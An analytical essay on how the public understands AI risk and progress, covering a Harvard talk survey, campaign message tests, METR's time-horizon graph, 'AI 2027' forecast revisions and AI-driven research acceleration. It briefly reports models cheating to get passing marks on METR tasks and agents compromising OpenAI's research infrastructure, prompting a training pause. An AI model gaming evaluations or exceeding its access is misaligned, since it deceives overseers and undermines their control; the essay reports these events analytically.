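*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared people's views before and after an hour-long event, a much longer exposure than reading a headline. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He talked for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might be better at interpreting human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

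Before and after the event, people estimated on their phones the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Among the 89 people whose two answers the researchers could match, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Kestin and Soares report a rise from 50% to 70%, using the middle of each range.

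The change looks smaller by other measures. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and six moved down. A median can jump by a whole range when a few people near the middle change their answers.

| How much people said they had heard about the subject before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
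| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers may have moved most because people who had already heard the arguments had less reason to change their minds. But Kestin and Soares asked about earlier exposure only after the event. People whom the talk surprised may have concluded that they had known little beforehand, which would exaggerate the pattern. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

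Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among people who had heard only a little before. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs, but a skilled speaker could produce the same rise by persuading people of something false. Chen and colleagues' videos also raised confidence, regardless of how they presented language models.

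The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending an evening among people worried by them. People who have just heard a speaker may also give the answers they think he wants, even anonymously. About 180 people attended and 129 answered beforehand, but 40 of those 129 have no matching answer from afterwards. Some of the least impressed may have left without answering again.

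The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The effects on this audience might not extend to people who would never have attended.

Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk, with the man who had interviewed him on stage. They disclose this and list most of these limitations themselves. An independent team should still repeat the study and randomly assign people to this talk, a talk by someone who thinks the risk is small, or a talk on another subject. If both AI talks moved newcomers toward the speaker's view and made them more confident, the Harvard result would be better evidence of how newcomers respond to such talks than of how strong the arguments are.

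### Which warnings make people act

Campaigners instead want to know what will get people to sign petitions and write to politicians. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction are a poor choice because people avoid reminders of their own death. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario such as "AI 2027", in which AI speeds up its own development, feels unrealistic to them. And they engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives, such as an AI takeover, than with ones they can easily imagine, such as their child becoming attached to a chatbot.

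These general findings from psychology don't always predict how people respond to a campaign. The 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war, helped to mobilise the public, although nobody had lived through such a war either. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

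In October 2025, they tested the argument on AI by showing 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, people saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about extinction did worst.

This method ranks messages well against each other, but it doesn't show how many of the 18, if any, would lead people to protest. The three messages about extinction are also a small sample of what could be said about it, and a single message about AI therapy lowered the average for the mental health theme. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone acted. In their focus groups, people who cared about jobs rarely connected the issue to politics and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The team comes from a campaigning foundation, a communications agency and a think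 tank, so its members have a practical interest in finding messages that work.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a stronger test that the British research group Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. The group randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On an index of that willingness, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the scores are relative to the highest one, so 14 probably doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

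The extinction message was the least effective in both studies, which makes the result more convincing. The most effective message differed, though Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test one about the environment. The share of participants who signed a petition also differed, from about 3% in Battiston and colleagues' experiment to more than 25% in this one. Some of that difference may come from how easy each team made it to sign.

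The forum post adds an example from outside the survey. About 300 people joined a protest in London in February 2026 against the risk of extinction from AI, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The two figures are only partly comparable, because signing a petition takes far less effort than travelling to a protest, and the people who signed were trying to influence a single decision about their own town.

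Concrete warnings may also have drawbacks. According to ScienceBlog, researchers at the University of Vienna warn that a heavy focus on job losses in public debate about AI can harm people's attitudes to democracy. A campaign against a data centre's water use can succeed without anyone involved learning how AI works or how fast it is improving.

### Worry and accuracy

People can think a disaster is likely and still care more about other things. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, 27% said that AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Some of the 27% may have meant an extinction centuries away. Others may have picked "likely" to express a general dislike of AI rather than a belief that would change how they vote.

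Support for regulation can also be high before anyone reads a warning. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by a group that campaigns on the issue, found 86% support for a guaranteed off switch. An experiment that used this question might find no effect on policy support simply because support had little room to rise.

A warning that makes people more worried improves their understanding of AI only if they were too little worried before. Accurate information can also reduce worry. When Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific information about how automation was likely to affect the labour market, participants' concerns fell. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, found that people who knew more about what AI can do were more likely to recognise its risks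 and support stronger regulation. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that knowledge does not always calm people.

Many of the techniques that raise worry work equally well for true and false claims. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* found in an experiment that vivid stories may be an effective way to highlight the dangers of AI, particularly if they put a human face on those dangers. The paper cautions that this can go too far, and suggests that the television series *Chernobyl* may have done so for nuclear power. It takes no position on whether more concern about AI would be good. In Wilson's pilot experiment, 79% of participants said that about three minutes of reading had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks. This measures how they felt about the text, not whether they could now tell a likely risk from an unlikely one.

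The rise in the Harvard audience's estimates doesn't show whether the event made them more accurate. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median answer to a similar question about extinction was 5%, though their question didn't assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. If the researchers were about right, the event moved people further from the truth and made them more certain, but if Soares is right, it moved them closer. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction in time for the result to be useful.

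Forecasts about nearer events would be easier to check. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute collected the public's forecast that AI would manage three-hour software tasks by the end of the year. That forecast was out of date by May. A frightening article that left readers' forecast at three hours would have made them more worried without improving their knowledge of AI's progress. An article that moved the forecast to six hours could have improved their knowledge, even if it didn't make them more worried.

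Researchers have started to ask more about expectations. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered in June 2026, randomly assigns people to one of three video conditions and then asks what they expect for the labour market, incomes and their own future. It also measures support for AI regulation and records whether people opt in to training for new skills. If the questions about jobs and incomes refer to particular years, the researchers can later check which video left people with the most accurate expectations.

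## How one graph of AI progress was read and misread

METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, published the best-known graph in AI in March 2025. It plots the "time horizon" of AI models, a measure of the length of task they can complete, against the models' release dates. Unlike Menon and Zhang, who gave people a date for transformative AI without reasons, METR provided plenty of evidence but very few predicted dates, and readers supplied their own.

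By April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to outdo each other's scores, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Star as *How do you measure an AI boom?* People who expected AGI soon, people who feared a catastrophe, and chief executives who were changing their companies' plans all cited the graph. METR has published its method in detail and publicly corrected readers' mistakes, so it is possible to trace how a measurement became a claim about timelines.

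### From timed tasks to a trend

METR starts with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark the results. The original set had 170 tasks, from jobs that take seconds to research problems that take about eight hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation turns these tasks into a score.

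METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8), or four hours, while the ordinary average is five. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

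AI models then attempt the same tasks as agents, six times each. Staff look for runs in which a model got a passing mark by cheating, and correct the scores. They then fit a curve that relates each model's success to the length of the task:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b* × log₂(*h*/*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* is how much the log-odds of success fall each time *t* doubles. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero, so *p* is 50%. The time horizon is therefore the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

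Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a horizon of 5 hours and that *b* is 0.6. An 80% chance of success means log-odds of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3, and halving 5 hours 2.3 times gives about 1 hour. The same curve gives these predictions for other lengths:

| Time the task takes a skilled person | Predicted success (invented example) |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% |
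| 2.5 hours | 65% |
| 5 hours | 50% |
| 10 hours | 35% |
| 20 hours | 23% |
| 40 hours | 14% |

So "5 hours" and "1 hour" can describe the same model at different success rates. The gap can be wider for real models. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14 and a half hours for 50% success and about one hour for 80%.

Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates. In the original graph, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR itself took the first step towards a timeline claim by extending the line and predicting that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take people a month.

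The predicted date depends heavily on the doubling time. Going from 5 hours to 160, roughly a working month, takes five doublings. That is 20 months at four months per doubling and 35 months at seven. METR's data support both rates because the doubling time has shortened. When it revised its tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period and 131 days since 2023. With the old tasks, the estimate since 2023 had been 165 days.

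Reports on the graph don't always distinguish the two rates. When METR published an update in November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) both reported that the original plot had shown a doubling every four months. They may have meant the version METR was showing just before the update, but readers would still think the pace had held steady since the first graph, although it had sped up considerably.

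### How precise the figures are

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In clarifications that METR published in January 2026, one of the graph's main authors admitted having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

Uncertainty about one model's horizon can also shift a forecast date by about as much as the choice between the two doubling times. If the horizon doubles every four months, it takes 26 months to reach 160 hours from 1 hour 49 minutes, but only 12 months from 20 hours 25 minutes. Forecasters who fit a line to many models are less affected than people who extrapolate from the newest point.

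The range was wide mainly because METR had few long tasks, and the best models were already completing many of them. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks to 228, and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In March, METR (2026) lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% after correcting a modelling mistake. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox gave the longest horizon as 12 hours and wrote that "we've just lost our yardstick", since METR could measure little beyond that. When METR added Anthropic's Mythos model in May, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

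The times people took to complete the tasks are another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for people who failed a task and for tasks that few or no people had completed. Counting the failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the timed professionals were systematically faster or slower than typical ones, by as much as individuals differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the slope of the trend line.

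That is reassuring about the trend, unless METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. The error would then grow with task length and change the slope, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this. Choosing different tasks can also affect the doubling time more than any of these adjustments did, as the change from 165 to 131 days shows.

Defining a model's time horizon differently can produce absurd results from the same data. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines it as the task length at which the model's success rate crosses that of the people METR timed. The figure in the title, more than 800,000 years, suggests that Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with those people. If better-motivated people could do twice as well on the longest tasks, its horizon would fall to 36 minutes.

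A measure that is off by a factor of two can't reliably show whether one model beats another by 20%. But horizons have risen from a few seconds to many hours since 2019, and no plausible error in the human times could produce a rise that large. Some critics therefore go too far when they say problems like these ruin the graph. In January 2026, according to The Star, the researcher Nathan Witkin called METR's evaluation "a hair's breadth from being totally useless".

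The update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has harder and more open-ended tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Faisal, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about a working week, and the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. But most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates, so the one-week figure is based less on timing actual people than earlier figures were.

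METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment. It asked them to design new tests of AI that its researchers could use, but its staff found none of the results useful. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with a rating of "borderline above the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are only a few such tasks, so they provide little evidence about how quickly models will improve at this kind of work.

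### What readers took the graph to mean

A 5-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person five hours. The most natural mistake is to think it means a model can work on its own for that long. Models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would. The New York Times article shows how easily human working time and model working time get mixed up. It introduces METR's work by saying that people wanted to know how long agents "could work before getting stuck", and only afterwards describes the timing of human experts.

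The article also describes the horizon as the length of task that an agent can complete "reliably", but METR's figure is for tasks that an agent completes half the time. Neither this article nor Faisal's mentions that 50% threshold, so readers can't tell that the same model's horizon might be a fifth as long, or less, at an 80% success rate. According to METR's clarifications, work where mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to spot needs a success rate of 98% or more. METR can't measure horizons at 99%, because this would take about 300 varied tasks in each band of length, with almost no faulty ones among them.

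Even readers who know about the 50% threshold may wrongly assume that a model has an even chance of success on every task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks it always completes can rely on it for those, so the 50% average may understate how useful it is to that user.

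Another common mistake is to read the horizon as a share of jobs. A headline about "a week's worth of human work" encourages this mistake, because most people's working week is nothing like METR's tasks. METR compares its test-takers to new employees or freelancers, who know nothing about a project beforehand. Someone who has worked on the same software for years would often be much faster. Most jobs also involve other people and results that a program can't score.

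The horizon also varies widely between kinds of work. METR found fairly similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen. The clarifications put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that AI was getting "twice as good" about every seven months. That figure is the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete, called its time horizon. METR points out that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over to AI, partly because a model that fails less often may fail in more complicated ways, which take longer to fix.

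Multiplying a task's length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 26 AI systems to estimate how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty for AI. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast progress on the graph may come from models improving within that easier range, though this can't explain progress beyond 30 minutes.

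To get a date for AGI from the graph, readers have to add their own assumption about which task length counts as AGI. A line that keeps doubling will eventually pass any finite length, so the date depends on which length they choose. One could also argue that AGI would have an infinite horizon, since it could do a task of any length that people can. The line would then have to curve upwards eventually, and the date would depend on how sharply it curves, for which there is very little data.

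Akimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, made both choices. He took a horizon of 60 hours as the mark of a "superhuman coder", assumed that the doubling time would keep shrinking, and started from the 14.5 hours that METR had just published for Claude Opus 4.6. He arrived at a forecast of July 2026. In November 2026, the horizon reported for the best models was still about 40 hours. The forecast was too early, though not by much if 60 hours is the right mark. A model with that horizon might still not code better than any person.

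### How common the mistakes are

Nobody seems to have surveyed the public about this graph. The evidence that people misread it comes from METR's staff, who correct the misreadings they come across, and from what journalists and bloggers have written. Sydney Von Arx, a METR staff member, told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph" in many ways, a remark the journalist Derek Thompson quotes. Staff are more likely to hear from people who are confused or excited than from people who read the graph correctly. A single case like this can show how a misreading starts, for instance when a reporter leaves out the 50% figure, but it can't show how many readers end up with a false belief.

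People discuss this graph partly because many people have misread it, so the public may not misread other measures of AI as badly.

The graph may not have changed most people's expectations at all. In LEAP, the public's median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2037. METR had just measured about three hours for Mythos, less than one and a half doublings short of eight. Even at the slower rate, the trend would reach eight hours by early 2027. People who knew the graph and believed the trend would continue are unlikely to have said 2037, although others may have seen it and expected the trend to stop.

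People who follow METR closely may choose the findings that suit them. In 2025 METR also ran a randomised trial in which software developers thought AI tools made them about 20% faster, but the tools made them 19% slower. Sceptics used the trial as proof that AI coding was mostly hype, much as enthusiasts used the graph to support their own view. METR later estimated that the tools had probably begun to speed developers up by about 20%.

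METR's staff disagree about how AI will progress, as LEAP's experts do. When the New York Times reporter asked METR's research leaders how likely it was that AI would start rapidly improving itself during 2026, their answers ranged from less than 1% to about 10%. Knowing the graph well doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. A METR employee who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence published forecasts for 2026 in mid-January and soon called the ones on software engineering "much too conservative". A better explanation of the graph could still stop people from believing that a model works alone for a week.

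### Whether the curve is bending

Every extrapolation from the graph assumes a shape for the curve, usually an exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) challenged that assumption in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* by fitting an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. An S-curve rises faster and faster until it bends, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. METR had reported that an S-curve would bend only in the distant future, but the curve they fitted bent on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

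Ge and colleagues' S-curve fits the data far better by one measure, with an average squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. They warn that the comparison isn't fair, because the two curves minimise different errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error counts equally for a model with a two-second horizon and one with a two-hour horizon. The S-curve minimises errors in the horizon itself, so the few newest models largely determine its shape. It also has an extra parameter, the ceiling.

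Results from later models have ruled out this S-curve. The curve bends exactly halfway to its ceiling. GPT-5, released two months after the bend, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and the fitted curve passes close to the data, so the ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. METR's best estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was slightly above that, though with a very wide margin of error. Claude Opus 4.6 far exceeded the ceiling in February 2026, the month the paper appeared, and by November the reported horizon was around nine times the ceiling.

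Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, which has held up better. In it, overall ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for "reasoning", the training that teaches models to work through a problem before they answer. The first curve bent in November 2024, just after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The second curve was due to bend in June 2026. Ge and colleagues proved that if several such technologies follow one another, their product looks roughly exponential until the last one bends, and then levels off. On this view, the graph's steady line comes from a series of separate breakthroughs and will continue only if researchers keep making new ones.

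An S-curve can at most double after its bend. If the second model is right and no new breakthrough has arrived, growth should have slowed noticeably soon after June 2026. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November suggests it hasn't, but five months is a short time, and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. The theory is also hard to refute, because its supporters can attribute any continued growth to another breakthrough.

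METR doesn't appear to have answered the paper directly. When people suggest an S-curve, it generally replies that it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different ceilings. What happened to the June 2025 bend supports this argument. But the argument also limits what METR can claim, since a trend that is about to level off would look just like one that isn't. Ge and colleagues said they only meant to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible.

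### From the graph to "AI 2027"

"AI 2027", a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is probably the most widely read timeline claim linked to METR's graph. It describes month by month how AI might go from fully automating computer programming to superintelligence during 2027. A scenario describes one way things could go, and its date needn't be its authors' best guess. The group has since also published forecasts and changed them several times.

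For these forecasts they built a model that used METR's horizons to predict when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. No particular horizon marks that point, so the forecasters had to choose one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, first required a horizon of three years at 80% success. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, this change alone brings the predicted date forward by about six months.

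The assumed shape of the curve has a much larger effect. According to METR's clarifications, one model parameter, which sets how much easier each doubling is than the last, can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

The table shows how the dates have changed. They are easy to confuse because they refer to three different events. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" is a harder milestone than an Automated Coder. A company would rather have this AI and no human researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

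| Published | Event | Date given | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | From fully automated coding to superintelligence | During 2027 | Scenario |
| About the start of 2026 | Automated Coder (Kokotajlo's median) | Late 2029 | METR's graph |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder (Kokotajlo's median) | Mid-2028 | METR's newer, faster trend |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (Kokotajlo) | 50% chance before 2029 | METR's graph, coding speed-ups and company revenue |
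| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (all the authors) | Probably during 2027 | Estimated speed-up at Anthropic |

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also checked their scenario against events, which they could do because it included many figures for 2025. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the events set in 2027 would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

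By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had lost some confidence in the graph. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they wrote that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did. They started to use other evidence, such as how much AI speeds up programmers.

Then in November the date returned to 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said the biggest single reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given under a 4% chance to a speed-up from AI as large as the one they now inferred. A surprise that big is a good reason to change a forecast,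 but also to trust the underlying model less. The forecasters published quickly, said there might be errors in the modelling, and made the forecast conditional on companies not deliberately slowing down.

Eleven days later, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such forecasts with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. On work the companies' own staff gave to AI, horizons at 80% success were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's graph were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and the path in "AI 2027" was more than 110 times longer than either company's figure.

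Part of that gap comes from the difference METR had always described between tidy tasks that a program can mark and messy work inside a company, so Naam's figures don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. They are a serious problem for anyone who reads a one-week horizon as a week of ordinary work, and for forecasts that depend on AI doing real research. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted, which would be harder to explain by the choice of tasks alone.

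Readers of the news could easily miss the revisions. The New York Times article of April 2026 called "AI 2027" viral without mentioning that its authors had changed their forecast that month. On 22 November, Faisal reported Naam's criticism of the original scenario but left out that the authors had returned to 2027 twelve days earlier. Two articles can't show how the press covered the changes overall, but someone who learned about the scenario only from these would know the forecast year and a criticism of it, but not why the forecast had moved later and then earlier again.

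## What a useful public account of AI methods would contain

Some news reports left out the 50% success rate behind METR's figures, and a predicted date without reasons gives people little to judge. A public account of AI methods could help with both problems by explaining how developers train a system, what people have measured about it, and what else must be true for those measurements to support a forecast.

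The table lists seven parts that a useful public account of AI methods could have. Nobody has tested an account that contains all seven. Only two of the parts have direct experimental evidence, and those experiments measured how people use current systems, not what they expect of later ones. The case for the other five is based on argument, and partly on mistakes that readers of existing accounts have made.

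| Part of the account | Reason to include it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| What training does and doesn't settle | People who think a chatbot looks up every answer, or that word prediction is a limit, will misjudge it | Experiment: after a video on word prediction, people accepted fewer self-contradictory answers |
| What later training and tools add | Some abilities improve much faster than others | Argument |
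| What testers measured, and at what success rate | Readers took METR's horizons for hours of reliable, independent work | Argument and known misreadings |
| Where the system still fails | People need to know when to check an answer | Experiments, with mixed results |
| What drives the pace | Readers can watch the causes as well as the results | Argument |
| Which assumptions turn a trend into a date | The same figures can give dates years apart | Argument and arithmetic |
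| What result would change the forecast | Readers can revise their expectations themselves | Argument |

### What training does and doesn't settle

Pretraining largely determines what information a model can provide without looking anything up, but it doesn't ensure that an answer is true or limit the model to imitating ordinary writing. Readers need to hear about both the errors and the abilities. If they hear only about invented references, they may assume that a model could never find a new proof. They may also stop checking references if they hear only about successes such as new proofs.

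A useful public account of AI methods can cover reinforcement learning in one sentence, but readers need that sentence to understand why AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. No experiment has compared explanations with and without it.

The account should also list the tools the system had. A model that multiplies two long numbers wrongly may get the right answer when it can run a short program, so a report that AI can't multiply and a report that it multiplies perfectly could both be about the same model.

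### Saying exactly what someone measured

OpenAI's researchers give many of their tasks to coding agents. In October 2026, the agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

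In these figures, "completed" means that nobody had to step in. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also counted successes in which people had helped. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded uncertain outcomes. The company changed its method before November, so the two reports' figures should not be read as one trend.

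Anthropic uses a different measure. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes an index in which Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad request while a person supervises. Claude also produced some of the ratings behind the index. OpenAI's 46% covers only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and Anthropic's 26% counts supervised work, so a headline saying that AI does 46% of the research at OpenAI and 26% at Anthropic would be wrong about both companies.

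The choice of tasks can change the result. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they gave to agents. If they learned which requests tend to work, the success rate would rise even if the agents did not improve. METR had the opposite problem when it tried to repeat its randomised trial of AI coding tools. Developers knew that the trial might bar them from using AI on any task they submitted, and one told METR (2026) that he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. A trial without such tasks will probably understate how much the tools help.

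Some published figures measure activity and are little help in judging results. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI's agents ran that month for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, a total that includes any time they spent producing nothing useful.

### Where the system still fails

The experiments with the Estonian students and the 2021 warning are limited evidence, but they favour naming specific failures over giving a general reminder that AI makes mistakes.

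Knowing how developers train a model helps people make rough predictions about what it can do, but a measured success rate is better where one exists. OpenAI estimates that between 1 August and 18 October 2026, its agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Someone who had learned that training with automatic checks favours programming might well have guessed the reverse.

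A useful account would also date the AI failures it reports. OpenAI's researchers complained to interviewers about agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed for the model GPT-6 Astra, but that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. An account that said AI contributes no research ideas would have been out of date by GPT-6.2 Astra.

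AI agents are still weak at open-ended research. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected papers written by leading agents. Kapoor and his colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve.

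Even in mathematics, someone has to check an AI model's results. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others. These manuscripts were a small share of the total, but a reader who saw only the announcement would not have known which three to distrust.

### What drives the pace

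Forecasters usually divide AI progress into training compute, which is the computing power a company spends on training a model, and better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. A method that reaches the same ability with half the computing power has the same effect as doubling the computing power. Multiplying the two gives what forecasters call effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of methods

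If a company triples its training compute in a year and its methods become twice as efficient (both figures are invented), its effective compute rises sixfold.

Computing power costs money, so sales matter too. Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Companies can spend that revenue on more chips to build better models, which then bring in more customers. If customers stop paying for better models, this source of growth weakens.

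Data also matters, including a supply of tasks that are hard enough to improve the best models and have answers developers can score.

New methods can speed up progress on many abilities at once. Epoch AI found that several measures of ability began rising faster around the time companies released the first reasoning models in 2024. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

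AI now also does part of the research that produces better methods. This could start the feedback loop that Good described in 1965, which the industry calls recursive self-improvement, or RSI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI's September report never spells out "RSI", even though it opens by calling for an informed public debate.

Work that AI can't do limits how much AI can speed up research. If agents instantly did 80% of a research project and people did the remaining 20% at their old speed, the project would take a fifth as long. Better agents couldn't shorten it further unless they took over some of the people's share. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and says limited computing power may also hold them back more as other obstacles shrink.

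Companies can also choose to slow down. In summer 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted work on Astra, and the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, so total use hardly changed. Limiting one model may therefore slow a company less than it appears to.

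### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic provides the most detailed outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research, and it helped move the "AI 2027" forecasters' date back to 2027. Over eleven weeks between August and October 2026, METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

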